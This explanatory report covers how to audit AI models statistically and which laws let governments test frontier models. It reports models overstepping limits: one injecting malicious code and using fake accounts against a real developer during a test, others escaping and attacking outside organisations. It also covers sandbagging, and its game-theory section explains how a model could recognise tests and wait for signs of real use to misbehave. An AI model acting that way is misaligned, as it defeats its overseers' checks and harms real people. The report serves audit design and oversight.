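If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 5%. A rate above 1% would therefore probably have produced at least one failure, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. By the rule of three, the upper bound after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. This approximation works well when n is above 30.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much in AI testing, because if the auditor's scoring misses half of all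 deceptions, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above 2%.

Even an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate may not be very reassuring, because a model that has a million relevant conversations a day could fail in 10,000 of them. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is possible when a computer can score the answers but not when experts have to read them.

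The trials also have to be independent. In the earlier example, 400 deception scenarios written from 20 templates counted as only about 38 independent ones. If the model passed all 400, the upper bound would be about 8%, not 0.75%.

One failure in 300 trials shows that the model can misbehave, but gives only a rough idea of how often. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%. One confirmed failure violates a standard that forbids the behavior outright, but the same result meets a standard that allows deception in up to 4% of cases, because the whole interval is below that limit.

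### How far one result should move an estimate

How far a result should change q, the estimated probability of a violation, depends on the detection power, d, and on how often the test fails a model that meets the standard. Here are the three families from the risk-score example, with this false alarm rate set at 5%:

| Family | q before the test | d | q after a pass | q after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
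| Help with biological weapons | 5% | 0.6 | 2% | 39% |
| Deceiving users | 40% | 0.5 | 26% | 87% |
| Deleting files without permission | 60% | 0.9 | 14% | 96% |

A model that passes the deception test still has a one-in-four chance of a violation, because the test misses half of all violations. For biological weapons, 50 out of 1,000 models would have the violation. Of those, 30 would fail the test, but so would about 48 of the 950 models without the violation. A failed test is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than a real violation. If the model also failed a second, independent test, the chance of a violation would rise to 88%.

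A failed test needs a second test when the fail means that a score crossed some limit, or when reasonable people could disagree about the scoring. An auditor who has a transcript of the model giving working instructions for a weapon doesn't need a second test.

### Stopping when the case looks clear

Auditors usually choose their next cases based on the results so far. For example, an auditor who sees two odd answers about refunds will write more refund scenarios and stop once the problem seems obvious. This is a good way to find faults, but ordinary statistical tests assume that the auditor chose the cases and the stopping point in advance.

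Suppose the standard requires a model to pass 90% of trials, and the model's true pass rate is exactly 90%. An auditor who runs 20 trials and reports a violation if at least five fail will wrongly accuse the model about 4% of the time. Another auditor checks after every trial, and stops and reports a violation as soon as a compliant model would have less than a 5% chance of failing at least that many trials. Two failures in the first three trials would be enough, for example. This auditor will wrongly accuse the model about 9% of the time within 20 trials, and is certain to do so eventually if there is no limit on the number of trials.

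Picking several topics to test separately raises the risk of a false alarm. If the auditor tests 20 topics, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one compliant topic looks bad. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for this when the auditor picks topics on hunches, because the probability of picking each topic is unknown.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what an auditor can conclude despite all this freedom. They define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of use, such as 5%, and in which the model falls short of the required pass rate. They then test two opposed hypotheses:

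- The model's hypothesis is that it has no failure mode.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that their way of searching will find a failure mode within a set number of tests and keep landing on it.

Strong evidence against the model's hypothesis means that the model has a failure mode, while strong evidence against the auditor's means that it has passed this particular audit.

### Testing by betting

The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each answer before seeing it. The odds are fair for a model that exactly meets the standard, so the auditor can't expect to make money from such a model, whichever topics they choose and whenever they stop. If the $1 still grows into a large sum, the auditor has good evidence that the model falls short.

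Suppose the required pass rate is 90% and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%. A failure has a probability of 0.3 under the auditor's bet and 0.1 under the standard, so each failure multiplies the money by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. Each pass multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. For a model that passes exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1,

so the bet is fair. Here is how one audit might go:

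| Trial | Result | Auditor's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | $0.78 |
| 2 | Fail | $2.33 |
| 3 | Pass | $1.81 |
| 4 | Pass | $1.41 |
| 5 | Fail | $4.23 |
| 6 | Pass | $3.29 |
| 7 | Fail | $9.88 |
| 8 | Pass | $7.69 |
| 9 | Fail | $23.06 |

The auditor's money is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, no matter when the auditor stops. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so the auditor can report a failure mode after the ninth trial. Four failures and five passes in any order are enough to reach the threshold, and three failures in a row would have been enough on their own.

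An auditor who runs out of time at $9.88 can also resume from that amount next week if the model hasn't changed, whereas restarting an ordinary test until it gives the desired answer would be cheating. The auditor must fix each bet before seeing the answer and count every result.

The method is poor at detecting small violations. If the model passes 70% of the time, the auditor needs about 20 trials on average, but if it passes 85%, which still violates the standard, the auditor's money will tend to shrink. The auditor can bet on a smaller violation, but will then need more trials to prove a large one. For a rare and serious behavior, the standard might be a 99.9% pass rate and the auditor might bet on 99%. Each failure would then multiply the money by 10, so two failures within 179 trials would cross the threshold.

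Proving that a model has passed takes longer. Zhou and colleagues show that no valid statistical test can usefully do this until the auditor has used up the tests set aside for searching, because the search might still succeed. After that, the auditor bets on passes instead. Suppose the search lasts 40 tests and the auditor then bets on a pass rate of 98%. Starting with the 40th test, it takes 36 passes in a row to reach $20, so the model can't pass before the 75th test. A single failure would require 19 more passes.

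### A pass is only as good as the search

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated an AI system that met the required 85% accuracy in biology and physics but not in chemistry. Its accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the easiest version to 60–77% in the hardest. An automated auditor could ask up to 250 questions. After each answer, it retrained a small neural network to predict where the system would go wrong, and usually drew the next question from the 5% on which it expected the system to do worst.

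This auditor found the weakness much more often than auditors who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling every subject and level evenly. The best version also adjusted the size of its bets to the failure rate it observed and allowed for a slow start. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only about 15 to 25 questions.

The fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those passes were statistically correct, since the systems had passed those particular audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof of safety. Every method usually passed a simulated system that had no weakness, but the better auditors needed more questions to do so because they kept finding the ones on which the system did worst.

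A second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from medical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, so it would have passed a test that required an average of 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given a list of categories.

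Zhou and colleagues also proved that a pass certifies the whole model if the auditor's search is good enough to eventually settle on a failure mode whenever one exists. Passing the audit then becomes equivalent to having no failure mode as the number of tests grows. Real audits are short and nobody knows how good the search is, so a regulator should publish the auditor's search method along with the pass. The regulator could also check the search by giving the auditor a model with a known fault.

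AI regulators usually have to write their own test scenarios, so a group of scenarios might make up 5% of their list but far less of real use. A failure found in such a group is real, but it may be too rare in real use to count as a failure mode.

### When the model recognizes the test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose instead that it recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails 1% of the time in real use, it will fail in only 0.2% of tests, and the auditor will need about 1,500 clean trials to rule out a real failure rate above 1%, not 300. In general, if the model recognizes a share s of tests, the auditor needs

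n = 3 ÷ ((1 − s) × r).

| Share of tests recognized | Failure rate in tests, if the real rate is 1% | Clean trials needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

The auditor can only roughly estimate how often the model recognizes a test, either by counting how often its written reasoning mentions one or by asking it afterward. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions, because a model may be able to recognize a test when asked without doing so unprompted. Discarding the trials in which the model mentions a test leaves less evidence. If it mentions one in 240 out of 300 trials, only 60 remain, and 60 trials without the tested behavior rule out only rates above 5%. The model may also have recognized some of those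 60 as tests without writing it down.

### Newer models that attack less

UK AISI ran into this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI (2026) said the actions caused no real-world harm.

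In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises of the same kind, running each exercise several times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
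| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but in 45% of its answers when asked afterward about the purpose of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from being better at recognizing tests.

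Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate in these tests is about 1%. If its real rate were 60%, like that of Mythos 5, it would have to recognize at least 98% of the tests for recognition to explain this result. If its real rate were 8%, it would have to recognize about 88%. Recognition could therefore hide a moderate problem much more easily than a severe one. The true bound is somewhat looser than 1% because each scenario appears three times, so the runs are not fully independent.

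GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but when it did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the attack being harmful or outside the exercise. A more capable model might get past those obstacles, and later OpenAI models did attack more often. A regulator should therefore record why a model passed, and be slower to trust the result if the model was simply unable to carry out the attack. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning before the exercise ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

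Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its software tools were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in real use. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise still counting bad behavior as evidence, because a model can be wrong to believe it is in a simulation. In the July incident, for example, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

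They also replayed that incident with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When asked separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person, so an auditor who had only asked the model questions would have passed it.

Small changes to a test can also change its results substantially. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra often misbehaved and added an instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unauthorized actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A regulator that tested only the clearer version would have learned little about how the model behaves when instructions are vague, as they often are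 in real use.

### A model that waits

Game theory can show what a model might do if it behaved as though it were trying to pass. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that may be inclined to insert security flaws. The company releases the model only if it passes all 1,000 tests, and people then use it 10,000 times. The argument doesn't depend on the model having real desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars had none, but they detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

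| What the flawed model does | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Average flaws in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws 1% of the time, regardless of tests | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and picks the best rate for itself | 37% | 10 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 10,000 |
| Sees a clear sign of real use 1% of the time, and waits for it | 100% | 100 |

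In the second row, the model inserts a flaw about once in every 1,000 uses. A higher rate would probably get it caught, and a lower one would gain it little. The tests catch 63% of such models and discourage the rest from inserting flaws more often.

The last row is the most worrying. I worked it out from their model by assuming that a test never contains a clear sign of real use. If the AI sees such a sign in more than about one in 1,000 real uses, it does best by behaving well whenever it is unsure. Adding tests only increases the advantage of waiting for such a sign, because there are more chances to get caught. The auditor is better off if tests are easy to spot but real use is not, since the AI may then misbehave whenever it sees no sign of a test, and some tests will have none.

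These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. Still, they give auditors some reason to study what real use looks like as carefully as they design tests. An AI model might wait to misbehave until it sees a customer's live payment system or a date later than its release. Auditors can imitate only some of these signs of real use.

A model might deliberately perform below its ability on a test of dangerous abilities, so the test shows only the least the model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from harmless ones.

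### How many families, and how deeply

With a fixed budget, a regulator can test a few families thoroughly or many families lightly. The number of trials matters less to this choice than one might expect. Here is the chance that a test produces at least one failure:

| True failure rate | 30 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
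| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

For a behavior that goes wrong one time in ten, 30 trials are nearly as likely as 300 to reveal the failure, but running fewer trials saves little time. Suppose a 300-trial test takes 50 expert-hours, 40 for design and 10 for scoring. With 30 trials, scoring would take one hour and the whole test 41, so the regulator's 200 hours would still cover only four families. To cover more, the regulator has to spend less time designing each test, and the tests will then miss more failures.

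Suppose each family has a 30% chance of containing a violation and, for simplicity, that there are no false alarms. The detection powers below are invented to show how the choice works.

| Use of 200 expert-hours | Detection power | Expected violations found | Chance of a violation after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 families, 50 hours each | 0.8 | 0.96 | 8% |
| 10 families, 20 hours each | 0.4 | 1.20 | 20% |
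| 40 families, 5 hours each | 0.05 | 0.60 | 29% |

Testing ten families finds the most violations. It also deters neglect best if the regulator picks the families at random, because deterrence depends on the selection probability multiplied by the detection power. That product is 0.10 for ten families, 0.08 for four and 0.05 for all 40. But each clean result is much weaker evidence of compliance than it would be after a thorough test. Testing all 40 lightly is the worst of the three plans because it reveals almost nothing about any family.

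I would therefore use moderately light tests for behaviors that are harmful mainly because they are common, such as flattery, and thorough tests where even a rare failure would be a disaster. When testing for help with biological weapons, the regulator needs a pass to be good evidence that the model won't give it, and a test that misses most violations can't provide that evidence. Betting helps with both kinds of test, because the auditor can stop early when a model is clearly failing and use the remaining scoring hours elsewhere.

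If the model recognizes most tests, the regulator should spend its hours making tests more realistic before it adds families or trials. Reducing recognition from 80% to 40% would raise the failure rate in tests from 0.2% to 0.6%, which is as useful as tripling the number of trials. The gain would carry over to later tests until models learned to recognize those too. If a model recognizes nearly every test, the regulator would have to look at real use instead, through incident reports or the developer's logs, which it may need legal authority to see.

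## Legal powers to choose and run tests

Of the main regimes that apply to frontier models in Europe and the United States, only the European Union's AI Act lets a government demand access to a model and test it. American states make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models when the developer agrees.

Many of these rules concern the developer's safety framework, a document that explains how the company will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Checking whether a company followed its framework is different from testing its model, because a developer could fully follow a weak framework and still release a model that deceives its users.

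The table compares the regimes as of December 2026. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are proposals in Congress. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on verifiers, which are private organizations that would assess developers or their models under government oversight.

| Regime | Who chooses the behaviors | Advance notice | Access | How often | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, if it requests access | Up to employee level or beyond | No set schedule | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale, or recall |
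| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | No official test | No official test | No official test | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer, in its framework | Yes, the audit is annual | As the audit requires | Once a year | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifiers and developer | Likely | Terms set under a new regulator | Ongoing review | Fines; government can block a model |
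| MONITOR Act (bill) | Verifiers and regulator | Yes, the developer applies for approval | Terms set under a new regulator | Before each release | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Little needed, since evaluators work on site | Evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external use | Government can block release; liability for harm to others |
| UK and US testing institutes | Institute, within its agreement with the developer | Yes | Whatever the developer grants | When both sides agree | No penalty |
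| White House accord | Company and the auditor it hires | Yes | By contract | No fixed schedule | No penalty |

### Checking promises and checking models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because developers write the frameworks, they decide which behaviors to test.

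Incident reports fill only part of this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states count it as a critical incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. But California excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it, so a developer could find this behavior in its own tests without having to report it.

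Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require them. The audit requirement does not set a minimum number of tests for each model, but an auditor could still learn something about a model's behavior, for example by comparing the test results in the developer's files with those it published.

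The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July divided the work between an auditor and a verifier. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the audit as annual and the verifier's work as ongoing.

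Supporters of an earlier draft of the bill expected verifiers to do more than read documents. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared verification to "an independent crash test of the products themselves". Under that draft, the US testing institute would have decided how much risk was acceptable, with help from outside experts and other agencies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a common standard, two verifiers could test the same behavior and disagree about whether the result was acceptable.

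The penalties also differ. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than the $2 million a developer saved by neglecting one behavior family in the earlier deterrence example. The July version of FRONTIER allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At that rate, a 90-day violation could cost $90 million.

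### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has held its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information it has already gathered is not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

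The power to investigate systemic risks leaves some room for random testing. The Act lists an alert from its scientific panel as a reason to investigate, but does not require one. The AI Office could probably draw a behavior family at random from those that might pose a systemic risk. Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would qualify easily, but everyday flattery might not. The Office would therefore find it hard to cover all 40 families in our example through this power alone.

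*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the Commission's procedural rules, allows much deeper access than outside auditors usually get. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the computers that run the model. It can also inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access must be appropriate to the evaluation, but may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can require a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot hold up a large test by answering slowly.

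The same rules could stop developers from keeping copies of test scenarios. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the tests. It would still have to confirm that the developer obeyed, and access to the computers might make this easier.

Companies can be fined for refusing access or for giving incorrect or misleading information. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

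Failing a behavioral test is not automatically an offense, though. To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the developer broke the Act intentionally or through negligence. Like the waiver for careful developers discussed earlier, this requirement could reward good paperwork. The maximum fine is a poor guide to the likely one, because any fine must reflect the seriousness and duration of the violation. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce, increase or cancel the fine.

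An order to act may matter more than a fine when a model is dangerous. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission tell the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, if initial evidence suggests a violation, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

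A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The unredacted file generally goes only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who cannot pass it on to the developer. If the Commission could treat its unused test scenarios as confidential, this arrangement might let these outside experts challenge a test without giving the developer's engineers more material to train the model on.

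Staffing may limit the Commission's testing more than the law does. The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. If a third of them did nothing but test models, those 12 people, working eight-hour days for 200 days a year, would supply 19,200 hours, enough for 384 test slots at 50 hours each. They could examine all 40 families in nine models a year, but only if each person could test every kind of behavior.

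### The dispute over research

The first major test of these powers involves models that escaped during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's wider set of requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

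*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. It also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and some lawyers think this covers both incidents. The Commission could answer that the escapes show the companies did not properly assess risk, which the Act requires developers of the most capable models to do. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it may not cover a model that escapes by accident.

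What the Commission can test also depends partly on whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses internally without selling them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds several readings of the Act that would cover such use, and examines the research exclusion as one of the main objections. A model that writes most of a developer's code could do serious damage before any customer uses it. If the Act treats that work as research, the Commission may have to wait for a release or rely on the developer's consent to test the model.

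The state laws depend less on release in at least one respect, since California already requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use. The July version of FRONTIER also covered those risks, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a model internally. In all three cases, the government would learn about some risks earlier, but only the SAFE AI Act would enable government evaluators to look for them.

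### Notice and fixed dates

When the Commission requests access to a model, the AI Act requires it to state its purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and specify the tools and components it needs. The developer therefore knows that a test is coming and may be able to guess what kind.

The Commission could still hide part of the draw, because neither the Act nor the procedural rules require it to list every scenario. It might announce an investigation into several kinds of systemic risk, then choose among them in private. But a request for a version of the model without its biological safeguards would reveal much of the choice. Requesting broader access would reveal less, but the Commission can request only what suits the purpose of the evaluation.

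The notice rule applies to requests for access, so the Commission could probably still test a commercially available model without warning by using ordinary accounts. It could use these accounts to check how the model behaves in normal service and save formal requests for tests that need access to the weights or logs.

Illinois's annual audit is less of a surprise, because the developer knows that an auditor will come every year. This matters little for records that cover the whole year, since a company cannot change in December what it decided in March without falsifying the records. It matters much more for behavioral tests, because the developer can prepare the current model for a known date. A company that releases a model every two months would also have six releases between audits. The auditor could make the audit less predictable by randomly choosing which releases and decisions to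 examine.

MONITOR would require approval before release, so no model could skip the process, but the developer would know that a test was coming and could decide when to submit its model. The developer could be uncertain only about which behaviors would be tested. A rule that verifiers always run the same published list would remove that uncertainty.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing surprise tests before release, because government evaluators would already be inside the company. They could watch a model develop and test it without first negotiating access. The developer would have less chance to prepare a special version for the tests, though the evaluators' constant presence could make their habits easier to learn. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

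None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state rules on outside audits and incident reporting. Removing that restriction would let states try different kinds of audit, but it would also mean more work for developers that must follow several sets of rules.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no general legal power to compel access to the models they test. A developer can limit what they see and how long they have to test, or exclude them, as Anthropic did with the UK institute before releasing Mythos 5.1. A developer that can withdraw consent can also choose which results the public sees.

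Voluntary testing is well suited to finding new problems. An institute can try a new method without first proving it reliable enough to support a fine, and a company may share more when it does not expect a penalty. Voluntary testing does much less to deter neglect, because the developer decides whether the test happens.

In the United States, the line between voluntary and compulsory testing has become less clear. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to new models. An informal system can put heavy pressure on developers, but a law would give them clearer rules and a firmer basis for challenging a decision. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, a June draft that would have established CAISI in law and had its director oversee evaluations.

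The White House has also asked companies to hire auditors. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a joint commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027.

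*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies choose their auditors and that the agreement sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Whether the public learns anything new will depend on what the contract lets the auditor examine and publish.

### Who should do the testing

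*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors get secure access to information that companies do not publish. Auditors would examine whole companies as well as individual models, covering misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would choose their own measures rather than only checking those the company picked.

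The proposal also sorts audits into four assurance levels. A level 1 audit, roughly the best that auditors do now, examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims, and consider risks across the organization. Level 4 would let them rule out any major deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible.

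These labels would help readers see that some clean audits are stronger evidence than others. The proposal would also make a finding expire when its assumptions no longer hold. For example, a pass on a deception test might no longer count after the developer retrains the model. An annual audit would then need extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring for changes in between.

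Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, oversight would not depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, makes a similar case in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants competing verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes because the technology changes faster than the law. Some of the people making these arguments work for organizations that assess AI or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but they also know how scarce qualified auditors are.

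The small number of frontier developers weakens the case for a market in private audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with about five leading companies, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Competition usually works best when there are many customers, and losing one of only five could ruin an auditor. The institute also warns that a requirement for government review will be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

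*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes. Public bodies were more involved when failures could harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, or a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, public officials help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors do most of this work and officials oversee them.

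Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could do more of the governance audits, security audits and tests that only query the model. The study describes existing regimes but does not measure which ones work best. It roughly estimates that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, far more than the 36 in the Commission's unit.

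### Choosing and paying the auditor

A private auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. If it earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years, a harsh report could cost it $8 million. This can affect which problems the auditor investigates or how strongly it words its findings, even if nobody asks it to hide anything.

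The best field evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

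An AI regulator could copy most of this design. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund, and the regulator would assign an auditor from an approved list, so no auditor could win work by promising an easy audit. Because few organizations are qualified and each has its own specialties, the regulator could not always assign auditors at random, but it could rotate them and have a second team repeat a random sample of tests.

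Stein and colleagues likewise suggest funding audits with both public money and industry fees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from choosing an auditor for leniency. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

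In the EU, the Commission selects the outside experts for its own evaluations. It can use an open call, a standing list or the Act's scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

This rule is difficult to apply because many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them while working with developers. For example, METR, SecureBio and Accenture all evaluate Anthropic's models or practices. The rule requires the Commission to consider such ties but does not make them automatically disqualifying. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent contract, it would have to train more of its own testers or accept less experienced ones. But without any exclusions, developers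 could influence the pool of experts by hiring widely.

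## A worked testing plan

Here is one complete plan, with invented numbers throughout. The regulator still has 40 behavior families, but it now has 20 test slots for each model instead of four. At 50 expert-hours a slot, that is 1,000 hours, or about 21 working days for a team of six. It divides the slots like this:

- 12 go to families drawn in proportion to their risk scores.
- 4 go to families drawn uniformly, so that every family has the same chance.
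- 4 stay in reserve, to follow up on whatever the first 16 tests find.

The European Union checks farm animals and animal products for drug residues in a similar way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1646* (2022) requires each member state to run a risk-based sampling plan and a separate random one. According to the regulation's preamble, the random samples provide information to guide later risk-based checks. Samples that inspectors take while following up a violation do not count toward the risk-based plan's minimum.

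### Drawing the families

Suppose the risk scores fall into three groups:

| Group | Families | Share of total score, each | Chance in the score draw | Chance in the uniform draw | Chance of being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Middle | 10 | 4% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Low | 20 | 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

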